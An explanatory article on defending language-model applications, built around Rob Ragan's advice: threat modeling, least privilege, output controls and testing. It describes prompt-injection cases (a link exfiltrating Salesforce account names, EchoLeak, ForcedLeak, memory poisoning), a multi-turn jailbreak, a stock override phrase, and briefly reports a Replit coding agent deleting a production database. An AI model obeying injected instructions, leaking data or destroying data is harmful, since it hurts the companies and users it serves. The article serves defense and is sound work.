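# Rob Ragan's security advice for organizations deploying language models

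## Ragan's work and his case for reviewing the whole application

Rob Ragan is a Principal Technology Strategist at Bishop Fox, a security firm that organizations hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses (penetration testing). Since 2023 he has advised organizations on applications built around language models, such as customer support chatbots, assistants that search a company's internal documents, and tools that let staff question a database in plain English. His main recommendation is to review the whole application, not only the model inside it.

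Ragan came to the subject from automated testing of web applications. As a software engineer at SPI Dynamics, he worked on two scanners, WebInspect, which probes a running application from outside, and DevInspect, which reads the source code. He also worked at Hewlett-Packard's Application Security Center. Bishop Fox's author page *Rob Ragan* gives this history and his current title, though the biography on the same site also calls him a Principal Researcher. According to Dark Reading's profile *Rob Ragan*, he had earlier been a senior penetration tester at Bishop Fox and managed its Atlanta and San Francisco teams. The firm's first machine learning jobs involved systems that gathered images for training self-driving cars, and the worry was theft of intellectual property. By Ragan's account, clients began asking about generative AI around the start of 2023.

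Most of his advice comes from talks and conversations. The fullest source is Ragan and Shih's *Tales from the Forefront* (2024), an interview that the venture capital firm Forgepoint Capital published on July 30. Earlier sources include a discussion with the software company Moveworks in October 2023, a SecurityWeek summit talk that December, an episode of the AI CyberSecurity Podcast, *The Evolution of Pentesting with AI* (2024), in April 2024, and a webinar that May. Later ones include a Dark Reading panel on March 20, 2025, and a podcast with CyberScoop on May 29, 2025. In its written summaries of the Moveworks discussion and the panel, Bishop Fox often reports a view without naming the speaker.

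Bishop Fox sells the tests Ragan recommends. *The Human Element of AI Security* is the firm's sales brief for them, and in February 2026 Ragan wrote *Most Security Programs Test a Fraction of Their Applications. That Changes Today* to promote its AI-powered penetration tests. A review of a whole application is presumably also a bigger contract than a review of a model, so his reasons need to be convincing without relying on his authority.

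### What happens when someone asks a question

Few of the companies Ragan describes train their own model. Most use an open-source model or one from a major provider, host it on a service such as Azure AI Studio, and build the rest of the application around it.

Suppose a wholesaler gives its sales staff an assistant, and one of them asks which customers have contracts ending in March. The interface, a chat window, sends the question to the company's server. The server adds the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. It may also search a document store and add passages that seem relevant, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model receives all of this as text and produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, a connection through which it can read from or act on another system. Here the tool connects to a customer database. Ordinary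 code runs the query and returns the result to the model, which writes the answer. The interface displays the answer, and the server logs the exchange. A model that carries out a task in several such steps, choosing its own tool calls, is working as an agent.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection both target the model itself. A jailbreak is input that gets the model to bypass its safety restrictions. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is called indirect when the text is in a document, email or web page that the model reads. Prompt injection works because the model receives instructions and data in the same form.

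### Testing the model or testing the application

Bishop Fox distinguishes two kinds of test. In one, testers try jailbreaks and prompt injections on the model and probe the layers that validate input or clean up output. In the other, they examine the integration, from the login to the database behind the tool. Ragan told Shih that clients most often ask for the integration test, but that some want only the model tested. He prefers to cover all the components and the security controls between them.

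Ragan argues for reviewing the whole application because his testers find ordinary application flaws in first versions that companies rushed to meet a deadline. In his plainest example, a chatbot's server files each conversation under a session identifier, a value that the user's browser sends with its requests. Bishop Fox found that someone could change the identifier and read another user's chat log. Presumably the server looked up the conversation without checking whose it was, a mistake web developers were making long before chatbots. The flaw doesn't involve the model, so a tester who only sends prompts would probably miss it, and even a model that resisted every jailbreak would not prevent it.

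Ragan also says that too many companies test the model's programming interface while their data leaks in older ways, such as when an employee exposes a cloud storage folder or copies files to the wrong place.

Ragan doesn't say how many applications he tested or how many ordinary flaws he found. His evidence is his impression, as a tester, of his own clients in 2023 and 2024. He found that vendors selling AI products had put more thought into abuse cases and layered defenses than companies adding a chatbot to something else, so his claim about rushed first versions fits the second group best. Still, the case for wider testing depends less on how common these flaws are than it first appears, because a single unchecked identifier can expose private conversations whatever the model does.

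Some flaws appear only when the model interacts with the rest of the product. For example, Bishop Fox got a client's assistant to put Salesforce account names into a link that sent them to the testers' server.

### Building the threat model

To find such problems before an attacker does, a team needs a threat model: a structured account of the system's parts, what could go wrong at each, and what prevents it. Ragan lays out no numbered procedure, but two of his answers in the interview contain the steps of one. In working order they are:

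1. Review the design early, while the team can still change it cheaply.
2. List each component.
3. Trace how data flows between the components.
4. State what input each component expects and what output it should produce.
5. Write down the business uses and, beside them, the abuse cases, which describe how someone could misuse the same functions.
6. Agree on a taxonomy of threats, a shared list of the kinds of problem to test for, and on whether the security or the data science team owns each one.

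As Ragan says, experienced developers will recognize nearly all of this. A language model complicates the fourth step. Code can restrict a refund form to an order number and an amount, but a support chatbot accepts any sentence, and rules that were once in code become what Ragan calls "conversational logic." The model's expected input is therefore almost any text, so the components around it have to enforce the firm limits.

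Bishop Fox's *Practical Measures for AI and LLM Security*, the summary of the Moveworks discussion, warns that running the model on a company's own machines is not necessarily safer than using the cloud, and calls threat modeling essential in either case. A later test does not replace threat modeling. The service Ragan promoted in 2026 can start from only a web address, without source code or a mandatory scoping exercise. It may well find a session flaw, but an outside tester cannot know which employees are supposed to see which customers unless someone has written it down.

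The table applies the steps to the wholesaler's assistant. The company is fictional and the entries are the author's illustration, not Ragan's.

| Part | Business use, with expected input and output | Abuse case | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Staff ask about their own accounts; a question and a session identifier go in, an answer comes back | An employee changes the identifier and reads a colleague's chat | The server checks on every request that the session belongs to the logged-in user |
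| System prompt | Tells the model its job and describes the database tool; the developer writes it, the model reads it | A user coaxes the model into repeating it and finds a database password | Developers keep passwords out of it, and no permission depends on its wording |
| Model | Drafts answers and quotes; assembled text goes in, an answer or a tool request comes out | A customer's pasted email tells the model to offer 40% off, and it drafts that quote | Prices come from the price list, and a person approves each quote |
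| Document store | Supplies sales guides and contract notes; a search goes in, passages come out | A supplier's PDF contains hidden instructions to the model | Named staff approve new files, and the application treats their text as untrusted |
| Database tool | Looks up customers; a name or date goes in, matching records come out | The model requests every customer record | The tool runs with the employee's own permissions and limits the number of records |
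| Output display | Shows the answer; text goes in, a formatted page comes out | The answer includes a link that carries customer names to an outside server | The display blocks links to unapproved addresses |
| Logs | Help support staff investigate errors; questions, tool requests and answers go in, searchable records come out | A contractor reads customer details in the logs that the database would refuse to show | The company masks customer details and restricts who can read the logs |

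The model is not at fault in the first and last rows, so a test of the model alone would miss both problems. The data flow matters as much as the list of parts, because one attack can involve several rows. The instructions in the supplier's PDF reach the model, the model requests records from the database tool, and the display turns the answer into a link that sends the records out. Each part has done roughly what its developer built it to do. A team that assigned each row to a different engineer and reviewed them one at a time could easily miss how the attack moves between them.

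The rows are not exhaustive either. For example, the interface row could also include what Ragan calls "denial of wallet," an abuse case in which a bot runs up the company's usage bill.

### How the steps compare with OWASP's lists

For the taxonomy in the sixth step, a team can use existing work from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. This nonprofit publishes widely used lists of security risks, including one for language model applications and another for agents. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition of the language model list August 3, 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, gives the ranking, and the table compares it with Ragan's 2024 interview.

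| Rank | OWASP risk, 2026 | Ragan in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Names it as a common target of model tests |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Describes the Salesforce leak |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Urges least privilege and warns about tools that can fetch and store files |
| 4 | Supply chain | Does not discuss tampered models or components |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Does not discuss it |
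| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Warns of denial of wallet |
| 7 | Misinformation | Tells companies to measure the accuracy of RAG answers |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Warns about access keys in system prompts |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Does not discuss attacks on the RAG index |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Warns about displays that render JavaScript, HTML or Markdown |

The interview matches seven of the list's ten entries, a good result given that it is two years older. "Excessive agency" means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that each user or program gets only the access it requires. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, written for the security vendor Akamai, Meiri (2026) explains that "hidden context" now covers not only the system prompt but also tool descriptions,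 user roles and workflow rules, which an attacker can use to plan a more precise attack.

The gaps mostly concern what enters the system before a user types anything. The Moveworks discussion did cover poisoning, and according to the summary, deliberate poisoning of training data is relatively uncommon in language models because the data sets are so large. That offers a deployer little reassurance, because OWASP's category also includes the data used to adapt a model and to build a document index, and those collections can be small. The ninth entry concerns the numerical representations that a RAG system searches. In a product that several companies share, a weakness in how these are handled can let one customer infer the contents of another's documents despite login controls.

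The ranking has better evidence behind it than earlier editions had. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in OWASP's September 2026 announcement that the project had tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third and unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth, while improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. But a ranking across thousands of incidents is a poor guide to the risks of any one product. The Salesforce leak went through the output display, so a team that skipped improper output handling because it ranked last would have missed the flaw.

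The list also has no specific entry for the session-identifier flaw. Its entry for sensitive information disclosure describes the result, but the cause is broken access control, which is on OWASP's separate list for web applications. A team that tests a chatbot only against the language model list could miss the flaw Ragan uses to argue for wider testing.

Ragan's account fits agents even less well. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the second list on December 9, 2025. Five of its entries extend familiar risks: agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities and unexpected code execution. Ragan had warned in 2024 that an attacker could use a model's tools to run code on the system behind it. His interview barely covers any of the other five, which are memory and context poisoning,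 insecure inter-agent communication, cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation and rogue agents.

Memory is the clearest addition. In Sotiropoulos's slides *Agentic Security* (2026), an attacker gets text into the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, which gives wrong answers weeks later. A data-flow diagram of a single conversation would not show this attack. Credentials also move in new ways. In another of his examples, a powerful GitHub access token leaks from one agent to a less privileged one, and an attacker then uses it to make a private repository public. Because agents can load outside tools while they run, the component list from the design review may be out of date by the time of an attack.

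The evidence for the agent list is uneven. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a named incident for six of the ten entries, including one in which a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database. They name no incidents for communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. The slides' examples for those three seem hypothetical, such as a false alarm that leads a chain of defensive agents to shut down a healthy network.

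Ragan had begun to fill the gap himself by March 2025. According to Bishop Fox's *The Promise and Perils of AI*, he predicted on the Dark Reading panel that 2025 would be the year of agentic systems and that attackers would use indirect prompt injection against their multi-step workflows. His steps still work for such a system, but if the wholesaler let its assistant update records and email customers on its own, the threat model would need new rows for the agent's memory, its credentials, any other agent it communicates with, and the screen where a tired manager approves its actions.

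## Limiting what the model can reach, accept and produce

Most of the controls in the wholesaler's component table are outside the model, in the database tool, the display and the approval steps, and Ragan's advice concentrates on the same places. Restricting access matters most, because it limits the damage when an attack gets past all the other controls.

### Access to data and tools

In a discussion with Shih, Ragan says the practices that carry over from ordinary software development include "secure design, least privilege, and segmentation of duties." For the wholesaler, least privilege starts with the database tool. Sales staff ask about contracts, so the tool has to read customer names and renewal dates. It doesn't need permission to read bank details or delete records, and if it lacks that permission, a prompt can't grant it.

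Segmentation of duties, usually called separation of duties, means dividing a sensitive operation so that no single person or program can complete it. Ragan only names the principle. In *Record 8.4 Trillion Won Withdrawn, Was AI Used?*, the South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) applies it to AI tools. He recommends granting the right to view records separately from the right to change them, and the right to draft a message separately from the right to send it. The wholesaler's assistant could then write a refund offer, but an employee would have to issue it. Lee also warns against connecting a whole administrator account for convenience, because that widens the damage from any attack.

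Ragan warns that attackers may be able to abuse API keys that developers leave in the system prompt or in other components. An API key is a secret string that a program sends to a service to prove that it has access. A user who gets the model to reveal the prompt also gets the key, and can then call the service directly, bypassing the application's checks. The team behind PyRIT, Microsoft's tool for testing generative AI systems by attacking them, treats such leaks as inevitable. In Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, the team advises putting only instructions and policies in the prompt that would be safe to make public. The key belongs in the server's own code or a dedicated store for secrets. When the model generates a request for a contract lookup, the code adds the key to the database call.

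When Shih asked about notable problems his firm had worked on, Ragan first named remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine. Some products let a prompt reach tools that make network requests or save downloaded files. An attacker may be able to use these tools to place a malicious script on the system and trigger it later by another route. Fetching a page and saving a file each look harmless in a design document, which is presumably why developers approve them separately and overlook the risk of combining them.

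The usual remedy is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a program can do little harm. In a blog post from August, the software developer Willison (2026) recommends running unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restricting their outgoing network traffic and keeping login credentials out of their reach. A reader pointed out that the attack Willison was discussing was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker's website. The environment around the agent had caused the exploit. A sandbox limits the harm from both kinds of attack, whereas a filter that looks for malicious instructions would have found nothing in this one.

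### Deciding whose permissions apply

Moving a key out of the prompt prevents a user from stealing it, but the model can still send the server requests that use it. Suppose the wholesaler's database tool logs in with one powerful account for everybody. A junior salesperson can't open the finance director's customer files, but the tool can, so the salesperson prompts the model to retrieve them. The application is then a "confused deputy", a program that uses its high privileges for someone who lacks them.

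The panelists in the Moveworks discussion compared this to server-side request forgery, an older attack on websites. An attacker gives a web server an address to fetch, perhaps in a field meant for a profile picture, and the address points to a machine inside the company's network. The server can reach that machine even though the attacker can't, and it returns what it finds. In both attacks, the program checks whether it can carry out the request, but not whether the requester is entitled to the result.

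According to Bishop Fox, the panel considered it critical to stop a model from making security decisions for itself or other models. Moveworks doesn't let the models in its own product determine who a user is or what that user may do, which depends on the user's identity. In the wholesaler's case, the server would record who logged in and attach that identity to every database request the model makes. Ordinary code would then compare the request with the employee's permissions. The check would give the same result even if the model wrote that the salesperson was the finance director.

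This rule is probably the most useful idea in the discussion, but it only stops requests that exceed the user's rights. An attacker who controls a legitimate user's session already has those rights. Lee makes this point about AI tools in general, arguing that a company should check both who is connected and whether the current action is part of the permitted work.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is a recent example. According to Binance's report, as recounted in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), attackers took over an engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On October 20 they used that computer to access an internal AI tool, which helped them compromise the machines of two of the engineer's colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets. One machine held a token for deploying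 software, which the attackers used in the theft nine days later.

AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) cites a person familiar with the incident as saying that only a limited number of Binance engineers had direct access to wallets. The AI tool still helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two of the important machines. If the tool checked identities, the attackers presumably passed as a genuine employee.

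Binance has not explained how the attackers abused the tool, so the case is not evidence about prompt injection. Ori Segal, who heads a security company, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that every other step of the attack was conventional, including the use of an overly broad deployment permission. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, though it also rebuilt or replaced the other systems in the attack's path.

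### Choosing what to accept

Ragan thinks companies put too much effort into deny lists of bad prompts. Nobody can list every sentence that might draw out a toxic answer or make a model ignore its instructions, so he suggests defining what a support chatbot is for and treating everything else as out of scope. A company can start from its customer support FAQ or from how it wants a support agent to act. Allowing only what has been specified is an old security principle, and he blames its neglect on data science teams who "think they can ML [machine learning] their way out of the problem."

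The argument for allow lists is more convincing for functions than for language. Ordinary code can check whether "look up an order" is on a list, but it can't reliably tell whether a free-form message is about a late delivery. The application needs a classifier or a second model to sort messages into permitted topics, and an attacker can disguise a request as a delivery question. An allow list of topics therefore depends on the same kind of fallible judgment as a deny list, although the judgment is easier because the list is short.

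General assistants and agents are even harder to restrict. An assistant that summarizes documents, drafts emails and answers whatever an employee asks has no FAQ to copy, and nobody can list in advance every task an agent might receive. A developer can still specify which tools the agent may call, which records it may read and which addresses it may write to. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an undated brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends limits of this kind, enforced by code outside the model regardless of what text the model has read. These limits apply Ragan's principle to the agent's tools instead of its conversation.

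Checking the user's request is not enough to stop indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's instructions are in the material the model reads. For example, an employee might make an acceptable request for a summary of the morning's email when one of the emails contains an attacker's instructions.

Filters that look for malicious instructions in the email itself can still help. The Forum recommends them to lower an attacker's success rate, but advises against relying on detection alone. Research has generally found that attackers who can study a filter and adapt to it get through much more often than tests with fixed prompts suggest. Ragan objected to deny lists mainly because they took energy from better controls, and he seems to have been right about that.

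An application with an allow list also needs a response for requests that fall outside it. Ragan notes that language models may not be designed to answer "I don't know," so developers have to build that response themselves. The application can raise an error, link to the official policy or offer to connect the customer to a person.

Ragan would also keep the model from writing its own answers on some permitted topics. If a customer asks about a refund, the application can display the policy's exact wording, so there is no risk of a paraphrase changing "may" to "will." He suggests involving a human for pricing, refunds and discounts.

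Each of these depends on the application recognizing a sensitive question. A customer who writes "the kettle arrived broken, what happens now?" is asking about a refund without using the word, and if the detector misses it, the model will answer on its own. A safer design also requires an employee to approve every refund before the refund tool can pay it. The approval screen should take the order and amount from the database, because an employee who sees only the model's summary can't check the request independently of the model. The model could still promise a refund in its reply, which is a reason to keep the detector too.

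### How account names left through a link

Ragan's Salesforce test shows why a model's output needs its own controls. A client had connected its assistant to Salesforce through a plugin so that employees could ask about customer accounts and sales opportunities. Bishop Fox's testers wrote an input that made the assistant retrieve every account name. The assistant then encoded the names and put them in the query string, the part of a web address that carries data to the server. The address pointed to a server the testers controlled.

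The assistant presented this address as a link in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and the client's interface made the link clickable. When a user clicked it, the browser sent all the account names to the testers.

Ragan does not match controls to these steps. The table does so, using his other advice, the Moveworks rule and ordinary web security practice.

| Step | Control that would stop it | What could still go wrong |
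|---|---|---|
| The crafted input reaches the model | The application accepts only the kinds of sales question it expects | The input may look like a sales question, or arrive inside a document |
| The plugin retrieves every account name | The plugin uses the employee's own permissions and limits the number of records | A sales director may be entitled to see every account |
| The model writes the names into a link | Code removes links from the model's answer | The code may not recognize an unusual way of writing a link |
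| The interface makes the link work | The interface activates only approved addresses | An attacker may gain control of an approved address |
| The browser sends the names out | The company's network blocks unknown destinations | The employee may be working outside that network |

The second control reduces the loss most, because an assistant that can retrieve only 20 names can't put 2,000 into a link. The fourth is the easiest to get right, since comparing an address with a list requires no judgment about language. Shih compared the problem to one in web development, where sites have long had to neutralize any code in users' text before displaying it. The model's answer deserves the same suspicion, even when the user is a trusted employee.

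Ragan does not say how the input reached the model. If an employee had to type it, the attack would matter little, because that employee could have just asked for the names. It becomes serious when an outsider can plant the text in something the assistant reads. In 2025, researchers published two flaws that let outsiders do this to major commercial products.

The first, EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files. Ravia (2025) describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, written for Aim Labs, the research group that discovered it. An outsider could extract internal data from the recipient's Copilot session by sending one crafted email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix in May, according to Infosecurity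 Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Willison (2025) identified EchoLeak as an extended variant of a pattern already seen in a dozen products, in which the address of a Markdown link carries private data out. Ragan's testers had used the same pattern.

Microsoft already had controls at two of the steps in the table. *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), found that the attack evaded both a classifier for injected instructions and the code that removed links. Checking the user's identity would not have stopped it either, because Copilot was working for a legitimate user with access to the data. The attack also differed from Ragan's test in requiring no click. If a display loads images automatically, it contacts each image's address as soon as the answer appears, so training employees to avoid suspicious links does not prevent that kind of leak.

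ForcedLeak, the second flaw, was in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. According to The Hacker News (2025), the security company Noma reported it on July 28, 2025, and it received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. It affected customers who used Web-to-Lead, a feature that adds submissions from a public web form to the customer database. Noma wrote that an attacker could submit a form containing malicious instructions, and Agentforce would carry them out when it processed the submission (quoted in Paganini, 2025, *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*).

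Salesforce had a list of approved addresses the page could send data to. But one domain on the list had expired and was for sale, as Noma explained in a passage reproduced by the news site Salesforce Ben. Anyone who bought it would have owned a destination that Salesforce's controls allowed. Salesforce secured the domain again and added further enforcement of trusted addresses. Allow lists remain the better choice for links, but someone has to be responsible for the list and regularly check that the company still controls every address on it.

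### Restricting what agents can do

The two flaws partly bear out the forecast Ragan made on the March 2025 panel. Bishop Fox reports that he expected attackers to use indirect prompt injection against agents, either to reach sensitive data or to execute malicious actions. He was right about the weakness, and ForcedLeak closely matches his description. But researchers found both flaws, and Reddy and Gujral record no sign that anyone had used EchoLeak in a real attack. Aim Labs had also reported EchoLeak to Microsoft two months before the panel, although the public learned of it only in June. The cases show that such attacks were possible in 2025, whereas Ragan predicted that attackers would carry them out.

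In all of them, the system could read private data, was exposed to text from outsiders, and could send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta." The Forum describes a proposal to prevent any agent from having all three at once, at least in higher-risk uses. For instance, an email agent might process messages only from trusted senders, or send messages only to approved recipients.

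A developer can also split a task so that each part lacks at least one of the three abilities. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, recommends this and advises keeping the steps small enough for people to review. The wholesaler could have one model read suppliers' PDFs and fill in a form with prices and delivery dates, without access to the customer database. A second model would use the database and see the completed form but not the PDFs. If the form accepts only numbers and dates, an instruction hidden in a PDF cannot reach the second model.

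CaMeL, a design the Forum describes, builds the restriction into how an agent runs. It converts the user's command into a short program in a restricted language similar to Python. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and enforces security rules.

If an employee asked the assistant to email the March renewals to a colleague named Priya, the program would fetch the contracts, select those ending in March, look up Priya's address and send the message. A contract note containing instructions to copy in an outside address would enter the program as data, so it could not add a step. If the recipient's address had come from a supplier's document, the interpreter would have a record of that and could block the email.

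CaMeL's protection is stronger than a filter because it doesn't depend on a model detecting the attack. But the assistant could still repeat a false delivery date from a supplier's document, and somebody has to write the rules about which data may go where. The design also suits tasks whose steps are clear at the start. If an employee says "read this customer's email and do whatever it asks", the email has to determine the assistant's actions, which CaMeL is meant to prevent.

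The Forum acknowledges that restrictions make agents less useful but gives no measurements of the loss. SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026) ranks defenses by effectiveness, with least privilege and separation of privileges first. It places filters lower, as one imperfect layer, and reserves human approval for irreversible actions. Ragan took a similar position two years earlier.

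Least privilege is difficult to apply when an agent's needs change during a task. One approach is to grant each permission only when a step requires it and withdraw it immediately afterward. The Forum notes that this works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from an inbox. The agent must either keep permanent access to both or ask its user every morning, and the user will soon approve the request without reading it.

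## Testing before launch and after every change

A record limit or an approval step may not work as intended, and one that works at launch may stop working later. Ragan urges even teams with tight deadlines to test early, while they can still drop a design that won't make it into the final release. The rest of his procedure is spread across Ragan and Shih. A team chooses what to test, turns its abuse cases into repeatable tests, builds software to run them against its own application, and reruns them when the code, the data or the model changes.

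### From abuse cases to test cases

Ragan prefers to test the whole application, but the scope also needs to include questions that a test can answer. Bishop Fox argued in February 2026 that penetration tests fail when nobody agrees on those questions. "Can a salesperson read a colleague's chats?" is specific enough to test, unlike "Is the assistant secure?" OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends deciding in advance which layers to test, how deeply and with how many inputs, and then reporting every threat category the testers skipped.

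Ragan gives no sample test cases. The table turns some of the wholesaler's abuse cases into tests, as an illustration.

| Abuse case | Test | Result that counts as a pass | Is the model involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee opens a colleague's chat | Log in as one test user and send another user's session identifier | The server refuses | No |
| The model requests every customer record | Send that request straight to the database tool | The tool returns only records the test user may see, up to the limit | No |
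| An answer carries data out through a link | Give the display a prepared answer with a link to an outside server | The link doesn't work | No |
| A supplier's PDF contains hidden instructions | Add a PDF that tells the assistant to look up all customers, then ask about delivery dates | The assistant looks up no customers | Yes |
| A customer's email demands 40% off | Paste in the email and ask for a quote | The quote uses the price list | Yes |

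The first three tests should give the same result every time, so one run after each code change is enough. The OWASP guide recommends the method in the second row because it shows whether access control exists in code or only in the system prompt.

Results vary between runs when a test involves the model, but code can still check them if the team defines a pass precisely. Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026) gives an example for a customer support agent that pairs a question about the electronics return policy with the tool the agent should call and two words the answer should contain. A security test could list tools the agent must not call. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) favor testing an agent's structure because tests from the user's perspective usually need a person to judge them and don't help find the cause of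 a failure.

A single run will usually miss an attack that works only occasionally. If an attack succeeds once in 100 attempts, 20 runs will miss it about 82% of the time (0.99 to the 20th power). A team needs about 300 runs without a failure before it can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%.

Red Hat mentions the scoring rule pass@k, which usually counts a test as passed if any one of k attempts succeeds. That may suit a feature the user can retry, but a security control should pass only if it holds on every attempt. A control that holds 90% of the time would pass a pass@3 test 99.9% of the time but withstand three attacks in a row only 73% of the time.

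### Why generic prompts find little

Ragan told Shih that most open-source testing tools need a tailored harness and that "zero-shot prompting won't be very effective." A harness is the code that logs in to the application, sends each test and records what happens. He presumably uses "zero-shot prompting" to mean sending stock prompts with no earlier conversation or knowledge of the product.

He doesn't explain the remark, but his Salesforce attack suggests a reason. The testers had to tailor the input to a specific plugin and interface, and a stock prompt such as "ignore your previous instructions" targets neither.

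Some attacks also depend on an application's own rules. In Bishop Fox's *You’re Pen Testing AI Wrong*, Brian D., a consultant, describes a colleague who found a safety policy that children should not play with fire. The colleague asked the model to rewrite it for adults, and the model suggested, "You should play with fire." The harm is trivial, but a general list of attacks would not include that request.

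Other attacks take a whole conversation. In an example from Bishop Fox's sales brief, testers began with friendly professional talk and gradually moved toward politics. They got past a commercial AI safety system and obtained a plan for a campaign to destabilize a Western democracy, including slogans and influencer budgets.

The test harness can fail without anyone noticing. *LLMHaxor Update* (Walton, 2026), written for the security firm TrustedSec, describes the routine trouble of keeping sessions open and detecting expired access tokens. Testers who format a message incorrectly may be testing the wrong layer. If the login expires halfway through a run, the server could reject every remaining attack and the report would show a perfect score. Mixing in harmless questions with known answers would reveal the problem. PyRIT's developers told Talk Python that they prefer to test through the interface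 customers use, partly because a tester who connects another way may reach the wrong model version.

The resource list for Ragan's April 2024 episode of the AI CyberSecurity Podcast included PyRIT and garak. NVIDIA's garak sends prompts meant to make a system fail, and its detectors check each response for a particular kind of failure. It can also encode, paraphrase or translate the prompts before sending them. According to Cankurt's *Garak*, version 0.15.0 added attacks that run over several turns and a probe for the tools an agent can use.

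Microsoft's PyRIT uses one model to write attacks and can use another to judge whether they worked. It stores the full conversations, and a person can edit an attack or decide the final score. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* dates version 1.0.0 to July 24, 2026, and version 1.1.0 to September 4. Version 1.0.0 added techniques from garak.

Ragan's remark about single prompts is out of date, since both tools can now attack over several turns. His point about the harness is less outdated. Walton found in September 2026 that garak had become much simpler to connect, but that testing language models was still not "point-and-click."

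When few attacks succeed, most of an automated judge's alarms can be false. Roman Lutz, a PyRIT engineer, told Talk Python that a score with about 80% accuracy was the last thing a tester wanted. If 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time about both successes and failures, it will catch eight successes and wrongly flag 198 failures, so about 96% of its alarms will be false. Ragan wrote for Bishop Fox in 2026 that developers would turn off a tool with a 20% false positive rate by the third sprint, or short development cycle. A person therefore has to review what the judge flags and a sample of what it doesn't.

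### When the code stays the same

Ragan explained that developers of ordinary software test each new version of the code. A language model application also contains a model with its own versions, and a new model version may break something or introduce a security problem. He wants model version testing built into the development pipeline, the automated steps that code goes through before release.

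A model update can break a control even if the developer changes nothing else, because some controls depend on how the model reads and writes text. The wholesaler's system prompt might forbid promises of discounts. The old model follows that instruction, but the new one might give more weight to a customer's plea. Code that removes links might miss them if the new model writes them in a different notation. A more capable model might also decode a disguised instruction that neither the old model nor the filter could read.

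The first three controls in the table don't have this weakness, which is another reason to put firm limits in code. The last two tests need to be rerun in full for every new model, including any backup model that takes over during an outage.

Changes to the data matter as well. According to Bishop Fox, the Moveworks panel also warned that models repeat internal documents that are wrong or out of date. An outdated price list in the document store can therefore lead to a wrong price quote even if the code and the model haven't changed. Forrester's *Please Test Your AI Agents Like At All* notes that companies often rerun a fixed set of questions only after a notable change, such as a switch of model. Tests run on that schedule would miss the outdated price list.

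### How good is 96.8%?

RAG does not eliminate hallucinations, the false statements a model presents as fact, though Ragan says companies often assume it does. The search may return the wrong passage, or the model may misread the right one. Ragan recommends building test cases into the system to measure accuracy and detect changes over time. He also asks whether a given use needs 100% accuracy or 96.8%, and how the company would ensure it. He gives no source for the 96.8% figure, which may be only an example.

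An accuracy of 96.8% means 32 wrong answers per 1,000. That error rate is probably acceptable for employees searching for a sales guide if each answer links to its source, but probably not for a chatbot that tells customers what refund they are due.

The company also has to estimate the figure from a limited test. Suppose the wholesaler asks 500 questions and gets 484 correct answers, which is 96.8%. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

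p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured accuracy and n the number of questions. Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.968 × 0.032/500), or about 1.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 95.3% to 98.3%. That is between 17 and 47 wrong answers per 1,000. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones employees really ask, which is hard to ensure before launch.

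Suppose a new model version answers 490 correctly, or 98%. If each version had received its own random set of 500 questions, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.8 to +3.2 percentage points, so the new version could be slightly worse. To detect a true improvement of 1.2 points with 80% probability, the team would need about 2,750 questions for each version.

The team can learn more from a small test by asking both versions the same questions and looking at the answers that changed. The new version might correct ten of the old one's 16 errors and make four new ones. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. If the new version instead corrected six errors and made no new ones, its score would still be 490, but the probability of a split that uneven by chance would be about 3%. The team should also run the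 old version twice to see how many answers change without any update.

The new errors are worth reading regardless of the statistical results. If one of the four concerns refunds, the new version may be worse for the business despite its higher average.

Average accuracy is an even poorer guide to security, because an attacker, unlike an employee, chooses inputs to make the assistant fail. An assistant could answer all 500 ordinary questions correctly and still leak customer names every time someone sent it one particular sentence. An attacker can also keep trying. If a crafted input worked on 3.2% of attempts, 50 independent attempts would give an 80% chance of at least one success.

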